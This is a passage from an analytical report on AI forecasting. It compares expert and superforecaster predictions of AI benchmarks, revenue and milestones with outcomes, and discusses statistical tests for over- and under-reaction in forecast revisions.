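Raking works if the people who answer resemble those in the same group who don't. This may be roughly true within age groups but is doubtful for lab staff. The employees who know the most about unreleased systems may be too busy to answer or not allowed to share what they know, and giving their colleagues more weight doesn't make up for their missing answers. Reweighting also can't correct for people who never appear on the sampling list. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts probably has too few lab researchers as well, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues it samples from.

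Another survey suggests how much the choice of experts might matter. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its organisers asked economists, AI specialists, the public and superforecasters (people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance, compared with 20% in LEAP's February 2026 survey. The public's medians were almost the same in both surveys, at 19% and 20%.

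The two groups of economists agreed much more closely about the effects of rapid progress than about its likelihood. Their median forecasts for US economic growth in 2030 under that scenario were 3.3% and 3.0%. Reweighting each sample to contain the same proportion of economists wouldn't remove the disagreement about likelihood, because the economists in one sample disagree with those in the other.

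The choice of economists may not fully explain the difference, since superforecasters also differed, with a median for slow progress of about 40% in the other survey and 26% in LEAP. Most of the other survey's fieldwork came before LEAP's, so news about AI may have changed opinions in between. LEAP's members had also spent months answering questions about AI. The other survey also had a problem with non-response. Its organisers sent about 2,200 invitations to AI company staff, some of them duplicates, and ended up with 27 in the sample.

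AI Impacts suggests testing for non-response bias more directly by paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. Suppose it offered $500 to a random group of invitees and far more of them answered. If they gave similar dates to the $50 group, reluctance to answer would probably have little to do with opinions about AI. If their dates differed, AI Impacts could estimate the direction of the bias without waiting for HLMI to arrive.

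## How resolved AI forecasts turned out

The dates for some AI forecasts have now passed, so analysts can compare those forecasts with events instead of with other forecasts. Forecasts made since 2022 have often underestimated AI performance on mathematics and programming tests. Forecasts from 2016 show no clear bias in either direction, and some predictions overestimated AI's wider effects.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

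In its first survey, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning at poker, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab would need no more than a year to build a system that could do it.

An analyst checked the forecasts in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones. The researchers' median answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected AI to get there 1.5 times as fast.

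The researchers were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave each of the 32 a 31% chance, would have matched their score of 0.21. AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code and more slowly in games and robotics, so their errors offset each other in the total number of milestones reached.

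A few disputed judgments can noticeably change the Brier score. After readers objected, the analyst accepted that AI could explain its own moves in a game. The forecast for this counted as a 10% chance, so the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. It would have risen to 0.24 if the analyst had also accepted that AI could write a high-school essay worth a high mark. Both sets of shifted forecasts would then have scored 0.29, so the researchers' actual forecasts would still have been the best of the three. The analyst also reversed a judgment about the strategy game StarCraft, but this didn't change the score because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

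The analyst's 90% range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15. At the low end of that range, the researchers had expected slightly too many, and at the high end, far too few.

The surveyed researchers predicted what a lab could do, but the analyst could only check what labs had publicly done. For example, the researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within six years. AI hadn't done so by 2023, but this may be because no lab had seriously tried.

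Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the date AI reached each of the same milestones with the researchers' median date. Six came early and six were late or overdue, which again suggests no consistent bias. But fifteen of the milestones had a median date of 2026, and nine of those had not happened when he wrote, so it was too soon to count them as late.

In 2016, researchers' median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, though they gave it a 10% chance of happening by 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that an AI system apparently solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. Fully validating the proof could take years, but if it holds, AI reached the milestone about 40 years before the median date.

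AI Impacts' December 2024 survey asked when a long-standing problem of this kind would be solved, and the median date was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

### The same milestones in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the 32 questions in the summer of 2022. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived before the new median dates and none arrived late. The earliest of those dates was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the forecasts. The count is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the researchers were too cautious.

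His other, stronger finding is that the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If their probabilities had been right, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

However, the nine early milestones included few separate surprises. AI had already reached three of them before the survey began, including winning at poker in 2019. Respondents may not have known this, or may have assumed the question meant something harder. Another five came from a single product, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey. Respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years.

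They also did badly at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. They again expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but it still hadn't.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four of which measured AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, with figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

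| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this counts against them depends on how closely the four results were connected. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If one underlying advance would produce all four or none, the joint chance could be as high as their lowest single probability, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That would still be a poor forecast, but failing to expect one advance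 is far more believable than failing to expect four independent ones.

Forecasters in the same tournament also erred in the other direction, overestimating progress in two climate technologies. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

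The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in all these areas, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Specialists may tend to expect more progress in their own field, although the wind experts surveyed in 2015 had expected too little in theirs. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, since simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it didn't beat "the trend continues". On the AI questions alone, "no change" would presumably have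 done worse than the participants, because all four results were large advances.

Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The analysis compared Metaculus's combined forecasts with a simple rule that estimated each event's probability from how often similar events had happened before. The combined forecasts beat the rule by 0.88 points on AI questions and 1.25 points on all questions. The margin may be smaller on AI questions because AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or because Metaculus asked harder questions about it.

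### LEAP's early results

Most of LEAP's questions concern 2030 or later, but some forecasts have already proved wrong. The best score on a fixed test can't fall, so a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low before then, but not too high. The size and number of these early errors are therefore more informative than their direction.

Expert forecasts for FrontierMath were far too low. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported a median expert forecast that the best score would reach 75% by 2030, and only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, the best score was already 94% in September 2026. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most members, but he forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025.

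The result on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro needs more care because sources give two different scores. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast that the best score on the test's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A reader's comment on the institute's post puts this at five of 15 problems. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if later problems prove harder.

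Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025 but doesn't specify the problem set. That score would match eight correct answers out of 15. But *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, also reports a best score of 53% on medium-difficulty problems, when the best model solved none of the hard ones. The 33% is therefore the safer figure to compare with LEAP's forecasts. It is more than double the forecast for 2026 and already equals the forecast for 2030.

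With only 15 problems, each is worth almost seven percentage points, so the score measures progress only roughly. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one hard problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was four more than any of those models alone but only two more than all four combined.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of software task a model can complete. Its 80% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, LEAP asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The starting value was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast was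 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd says most people had expected three hours and counts this as another underestimate. The result passed the public's median forecast but fell about 20 minutes short of the experts'. With more than seven months of the year left, the experts' forecast was likely to prove too low, but this result alone didn't show that.

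LEAP's forecast of AI use at work had a different problem, an outdated baseline. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual share was 5.7%. But the panelists had started from 2% instead of the more current figure of 4.1%. Their forecast therefore implied that use would double, while going from 4.1% to 5.7% is a rise of about 40%. If the figures are comparable, the panelists underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated how fast it would grow.

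AI revenue grew faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd says it had already reached $100 billion by July, but he thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may be too high.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

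If experts underestimate AI because they are sceptical about it, enthusiasts should make more accurate forecasts. The publisher AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The table shows their results as given in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

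| Measure | Value when surveyed | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
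| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the five benchmarks, two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. This is a much better record than LEAP's on FrontierMath, but the timing of the survey helped. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median forecast made before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers.

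General optimism about AI made little difference to accuracy. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Enthusiasm may explain the error on SWE-bench Verified. The median forecast was 88%, but all the models that Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have needed to do slightly better than all of them combined.

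The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting figure participants saw, $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date. The median forecast was 3.4 times that figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and 3.4 times that would have been about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

The participants also forecast OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same rise for a model's ability to act autonomously. Both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so the forecasts for it can't be scored.

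A model could reach the high rating by giving meaningfully better help to someone with basic training who wanted to create such a threat. Many participants had expected models to struggle to invent new threats and overlooked how much they might help beginners. The Forecasting Research Institute published its own study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, in July 2025. Epoch AI says superforecasters and biology experts had drastically underestimated how much help AI models could give.

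These results concern what models can do, not how much harm they have caused. A higher rating from OpenAI doesn't mean that anyone has used a model to make a weapon. The rating also depends on OpenAI's judgment, and some participants expected the company to avoid reporting high risks, so a low forecast could reflect doubts about the company as well as the technology.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

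AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and then becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, estimated how fast events were moving compared with its predictions. For example, if an advance was predicted to take six months and took eight, the pace would be 75%.

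Overall, they put the pace of measurable progress in 2025 at about 65%. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start, but they considered this a worse measure.

The results varied widely by subject. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, only slightly above the starting point of 72%. OpenAI reached the forecast value of $500 billion in October, rather than the forecast date of June 2025. Its revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

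Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 66% as fast as the curve in the graph originally published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario.

Several public figures also predicted too much too soon. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of five settled predictions had come true. The success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

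- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years
- Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Five predictions are too few to show how often such people are wrong, and the Ledger deliberately picks the loudest claims. Some of its criteria are also debatable. Hinton predicted that AI would do better than radiologists, but the Ledger graded him on whether the number of radiologists fell. It rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, which shows that radiologists did not become obsolete, but not whether AI could read scans better than they could. A comment in *2025 in AI predictions* is less definite than the Ledger about Amodei's prediction, calling it "probably wrong" but allowing that the true share of code written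 by AI might be high.

Todd judges AI company leaders less harshly. He says that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months. This is compatible with the Ledger's results, because a prediction that comes true a few months late is a complete failure if analysts score only whether it met its deadline, but a small error if they measure the delay.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. *2025 in AI predictions* credits the AI critic Gary Marcus with correctly forecasting that no system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. But Todd notes that Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and that forecast now looks right.

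Other claims by company leaders have not yet been resolved. In 2025, Amodei said that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. If he is wrong, experts who expected slower progress will have been more accurate on this broader question, despite their errors on benchmarks.

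### Beyond benchmark scores

The claim that experts underestimate AI is strongest for mathematics and programming and weaker for physical tasks. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of folding laundry as well as people within five and a half years, but by early 2023 it couldn't.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have erred in both directions. AI revenue grew faster than AI Digest's participants expected, while public concern grew much less than they expected. Both depend on how people react to AI, so forecasters don't simply underestimate the technology and overestimate its effects.

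Forecasts that AI would have small effects on the economy have held so far. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues noted that AI's overall effect on employment remained small, although some evidence suggested that companies were hiring fewer young workers for the jobs most exposed to AI. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI had still not had a large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

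These forecasts deserve only modest credit, because national output and employment seldom change sharply within a year or two and a forecast of "no change" would also have been right. High benchmark scores haven't yet brought large economic effects, but those effects could come later, once companies have reorganised their work around AI. The results so far are therefore little help in judging whether forecasts for 2030 or 2040 are too low.

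### One surprise or several

Epoch AI points out that models that do well on FrontierMath and OSWorld also tend to do well on the other benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, perhaps because all of them partly measure the same general ability. If the forecast errors on ten benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they would give less information than two independent errors.

Todd's account of his own mistakes supports this. In early 2025, he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and this one assumption made several of his forecasts too low. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On the steady trend he describes, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

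However, AI Digest's participants were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified in the same year. A single misjudgment about the speed of AI progress can't explain both errors. Scores also depend on each test's own difficulties and on how much effort companies put into it.

Grouping the forecasts by when people made them gives a better idea of how much evidence there is. The 2016 forecasts had no clear bias. AI Impacts' second survey and the tournament both took place in 2022, before ChatGPT, and both underestimated the progress that followed. LEAP's forecasts from 2025 were again too low for mathematics and programming. If 2022 and 2025 were independent periods, an unbiased panel would underestimate progress in both a quarter of the time. They were not fully independent, because some of the progress that surprised the 2022 forecasters happened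 in 2025.

Forecasters may also have learned from these errors. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

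## What forecast revisions reveal before the outcome

Nobody knows yet whether AI researchers expect HLMI too early or too late. But organisers have asked some AI questions more than once, and the way forecasts change can reveal a fault before the outcome is known.

### Why good forecasts change unpredictably

A revision is the new forecast of an event minus the previous one. Suppose an economist forecasts inflation of 2% for next year but already expects to raise her forecast to 3% next month, because oil prices have jumped and she hasn't updated her model. If she used everything she knew, she would forecast 3% now, and next month's revision would depend only on news that hasn't reached her. That news could raise or lower her forecast, and on average she should expect no change.

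A run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove a fault, since good news can arrive three times in a row. The forecasts are faulty only if earlier revisions help to predict later ones. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested for this in fixed-event forecasts. In its simplest form, the test fits a line:

revision = a + λ × previous revision

If forecasters use their information well, λ is zero. A positive λ means they under-react, absorbing news in several small steps, while a negative λ means they over-react and then partly reverse. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation between revisions.

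The result suggests a correction that analysts can make before they know the outcome. If λ is 0.5 and a panel has just raised its forecast by 0.4 points, an analyst would expect further rises of 0.2, 0.1 and so on, adding up to 0.4, and could add the whole 0.4 now. This works only if λ stays the same, and even a large set of revisions may cover too short a period to show whether it does. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions, all from 1978 to 1982.

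Often there are only a few forecasts of each event. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that pooling revisions across events makes the test more powerful. Pooling doesn't help with HLMI, which is a single event, unless a panel also revises its forecasts of other events.

### Individuals over-react while their average under-reacts

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) instead asked whether revisions predict errors. Their regression is

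outcome − forecast = β₀ + β₁ × revision

The error here is outcome minus forecast, the reverse of the signed error in earlier sections. If β₁ is positive, outcomes tend to be higher than the new forecast after a rise, so the forecast didn't rise enough. If β₁ is negative, it rose too much. The estimated β₁ for the average US inflation forecast in the Philadelphia survey was 1.2, so when the average rose by half a point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by 0.6 points.

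Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on both average and individual forecasts of 22 series, including growth, unemployment and interest rates, from the Philadelphia and Blue Chip surveys. Of the 22 series, β₁ was positive in 17 when they used the average forecast and negative in 14 when they used individual forecasts. The table shows five series from the Philadelphia survey.

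| Forecast | β₁ for the average forecast | β₁ for individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP growth | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Ten-year government bond rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The signs in the first two rows can both be right, even though they look contradictory, because forecasters see different information. Suppose inflation has been 2% and will be 4%. Half the forecasters see data that suggest 2%, and the other half see data that suggest 6%. The data are unreliable, so forecasters should move only halfway from 2% toward the figure they see. The first half should stay at 2% and the second half should go to 4%. Instead, everyone moves three-quarters of the way, so the second half goes to 5%, one point too high. The average forecast is 3.5%, still half a point too low.

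Each forecaster gives too much weight to their own data and none to the data others have seen. If this happened over many years, with errors in the data about as large as the typical change in inflation, β₁ would be −0.33 for individual forecasters and +0.33 for the average forecast. The over-reaction in this example matches Bordalo and colleagues' estimate that forecasters typically react to news about 50% more than they should.

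An analyst who sees only the panel's average should therefore usually move that average further in the direction of its latest revision, while one who adjusts individual experts' forecasts should usually move each one part of the way back toward its previous value.

Careless answers can look like over-reaction. If someone types 3.5% instead of 3%, the revision is half a point too high and the error half a point too low, which makes β₁ more negative. Bordalo and colleagues checked this by using revisions for one quarter to predict errors for another, and individuals still appeared to over-react. However, individuals under-reacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates.

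The bias may not be stable over time either. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* concludes that β₀ and β₁ did not stay constant for US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021. The direction of the bias can also change after a single event. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry found that expectations under-react at first to the main shocks behind the business cycle but later overshoot. To correct for this, an analyst would have to move the forecast further in the direction of the revision at first and pull it back later, without knowing when to switch.

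Both versions of the regression need outcomes, because they measure errors. They can't yet test forecasts of HLMI.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

For probabilities, there is a test that doesn't need outcomes. It comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. If someone updates correctly, then over any period

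expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 0.5 chance and will learn something tomorrow that changes this to either 0.8 or 0.2. In both cases the movement is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16.

The general result takes one line of algebra. If a probability changes from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

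The left side is excess movement, which is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because the forecaster already knows p, and q must equal p on average.

Suppose an expert revises her probability three times over four rounds, from 0.20 to 0.35, then to 0.30 and finally to 0.45. The movement is 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.0475. Her uncertainty has risen by 0.0875, from 0.16 to 0.2475. Excess movement is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty, which is negative here, so it equals 0.0475 − (−0.0875) = 0.135.

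This proves nothing about her, because the rule holds only on average. Suppose a different forecaster starts at 0.20 and will move to 0.45 with probability 4/9 or to zero with probability 5/9. This is correct updating, because the expected new forecast, 4/9 × 0.45, is also 0.20. Excess movement is +0.15 if the forecast rises and −0.12 if it falls, and these average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. An analyst who saw only the rise would wrongly suspect over-reaction.

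A single sequence can count as evidence only if the forecast moves a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives a forecaster who starts at 0.20 and updates correctly less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2, which is more than forty times the movement in this example. For a test based on averages, they suggest using data with total movement of at least 3, or about 63 sequences like this one.

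The analysis covers forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, made by more than 3,000 people between 2011 and 2014. Movement in these forecasts was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People who moved too much on one event also tended to do so on others, which suggests that correcting forecasters individually could work.

Excess movement usually suggests over-reaction, but a slow forecaster can produce it too. If a forecaster's probability rises slowly and predictably from 0.1 to 0.4, it moves toward 0.5, where uncertainty is highest, so the excess is positive. The same slow rise from 0.6 to 0.9 would produce a negative excess. The analyst therefore also needs to check the direction of the revisions. A panel that was slow to accept rapid AI progress would probably start with low probabilities, so its slow revisions could be mistaken for over-reaction.

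Noise also raises movement. If the answers contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, each revision adds 0.005 to the expected movement, even if the expert's real opinion never changes. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that this can make a rational forecaster appear to overreact.

Another check is whether forecasters become more certain as the outcome date approaches, as they should on average. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that professional forecasters do.

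### Four AI surveys and three changes

Portfolio gives the years in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in all four AI Impacts surveys.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Some sources, including *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the 2022 date at 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts' paper on the 2023 survey, implies the same date by describing 2047 as 13 years earlier.

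Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date moved 19 years earlier, and the wait fell by 27 years because eight years had also passed. All three changes were in the same direction, which is weak evidence that researchers were slow to absorb news about AI and that the next survey will give an earlier date again. If each change were equally likely to go either way, three would agree in direction a quarter of the time. Nordhaus's test could use only two pairs of consecutive changes.

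AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, so the changes aren't true revisions either. Between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved most, AI Impacts added publication venues and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so both the people and the news had changed. Comparing only authors from the original two conferences would remove the difference in venues, but most of them could still be different people. The move from 2047 to 2042 is better evidence of a change of opinion because AI Impacts used the same venues both times, but it may have been a sensible response to new developments in 2024. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports experiments in which people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If this applies to AI researchers, they may have under-reacted to ChatGPT and over-reacted to smaller advances, so the direction of the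 correction would depend on how strong each piece of news was.

### Why a median date can move predictably

Even if AI Impacts had surveyed the same people each time, their median dates could have moved predictably without any error in their reasoning. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that current methods will produce HLMI in 2040 and a 60% chance that they will fail and HLMI will arrive in 2100. Her median is 2100. Suppose also that an experiment next year will show whether current methods will work. Her median will then either fall to 2040 or stay at 2100, so she can expect it to fall by an average of 24 years (40% of 60), even though she is using all her information correctly.

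Her probability of HLMI by 2050 does obey the rule. It is 40% now and will be either 100% or 0% next year, with an expected value of 40%. Her mean date also obeys it, since it is 2076 now and its expected value next year is 2076. But if an expert reports only a mean date, no amount of movement is clearly too much. Augenblick and Rabin show that correct updating could produce any sequence of means, however erratic, if the possible outcomes are far enough apart. To judge the movement, the analyst would also need to know the expert's uncertainty about the date.

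Forecast dates can move later simply because time passes without high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving. Suppose HLMI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year. The median is then always about 23 years away, so each year without HLMI moves the date a year later. The chance that it arrives within a fixed 20-year deadline starts at 45.6% and falls to 43.9% after one year without it. The expected change is still zero, because this fall is offset by the 3% chance that HLMI arrives during the year and the probability jumps to 100%. Every forecast sequence collected so far comes from years in which HLMI didn't arrive, so some drift toward later dates wouldn't be a sign of bias. The AI Impacts dates moved earlier despite this effect, so either the news was encouraging enough to outweigh it or the samples differed.

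Dates can also exaggerate small changes in opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 50% date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That is a change of 48 years, compared with about 12 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The combined probability of full automation rises very slowly over the next century, so raising it by a few percentage points can bring the 50% date forward by decades. The larger shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that respondents were four times as surprised about occupations as about tasks.

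### Panelists who answered twice

LEAP provides true revisions because the same people answered twice. Its first survey, in mid-2025, asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over the levels of forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century") and agriculture at level 9 ("millennium"). LEAP repeated the question in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, making it the first question on which the organisers had collected updates.

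The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

These averages don't show the large changes in both directions. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some may have interpreted the same news differently, and others may have forgotten their first answer and given a slightly different one. The superforecasters' new average was almost the same as the experts' original one. The superforecasters may have under-reacted before, or the experts' published forecasts may have influenced them, in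 which case the revision would be little evidence of who was right.

One revision can't show whether later revisions are predictable. The organisers would need to ask the question a third time and see whether panelists who raised their forecasts raised them again. A careless answer in the second survey would make the two revisions point in opposite directions, so it would be safer to use a panelist's revision on one question to predict their next revision on another, as Bordalo and colleagues did with different quarters.

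The organisers could run Augenblick and Rabin's test on the existing answers by applying it to each person's probabilities instead of their expected level. With several levels, the movements for all the levels should add up, on average, to the total fall in uncertainty. If each of the 264 panelists moved 10 percentage points from one level to another, the total movement would be about 5.3. That exceeds the suggested minimum of 3, but panelists read much of the same news, so their revisions aren't independent. The 264 panelists would count as about 19 independent ones if any two panelists' revisions had a correlation of 0.05, and as about five if the correlation were 0.2. One impressive model released shortly before the second survey could make the whole panel appear to underreact or overreact, depending on what happened next.

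### Metaculus dates that moved later

Not all AI forecasts have moved earlier. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that many did in late 2024 and early 2025 because of OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models, but that the Metaculus date for "strong AGI" had moved later, to about November 2033. ABC Money is a weak, secondhand source for the Metaculus figure, but a move to a later date would be unsurprising.

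If forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier after o3 and then moved them back without any disappointing news, that would suggest over-reaction. But AI progress may have disappointed them, or the dates may have moved later because another year had passed without AGI. Some of the movement may also reflect a change in which Metaculus users were forecasting. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need the same users' probabilities for a fixed deadline, such as AGI by 2035, before and after each piece of news.

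Even good data of this kind would test only how forecasters respond to news. A panel that gave a 5% chance of HLMI by 2040 in every round would have no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so its excess movement would be zero. It would keep passing the test until HLMI arrived or the deadline was close, whether the right probability was 5% or 50%.

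## Adjusting new forecasts by past errors

Analysts can use outcomes to detect a steady bias in a panel that never revises its forecasts, which they can't do from revisions alone. Once some outcomes are known, the obvious remedy is to assume that the next forecast will miss by as much as the earlier ones did. However, it is hard to judge how much of the past error will recur.

### Shifts and multipliers

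An additive correction subtracts the average past error (forecast minus outcome) from the new forecast. If a panel's inflation forecasts have averaged half a point too low, its next forecast of 2% becomes 2.5%. A multiplicative correction divides the new forecast by the average past ratio of forecast to outcome, which suits quantities that grow in proportion to their size.

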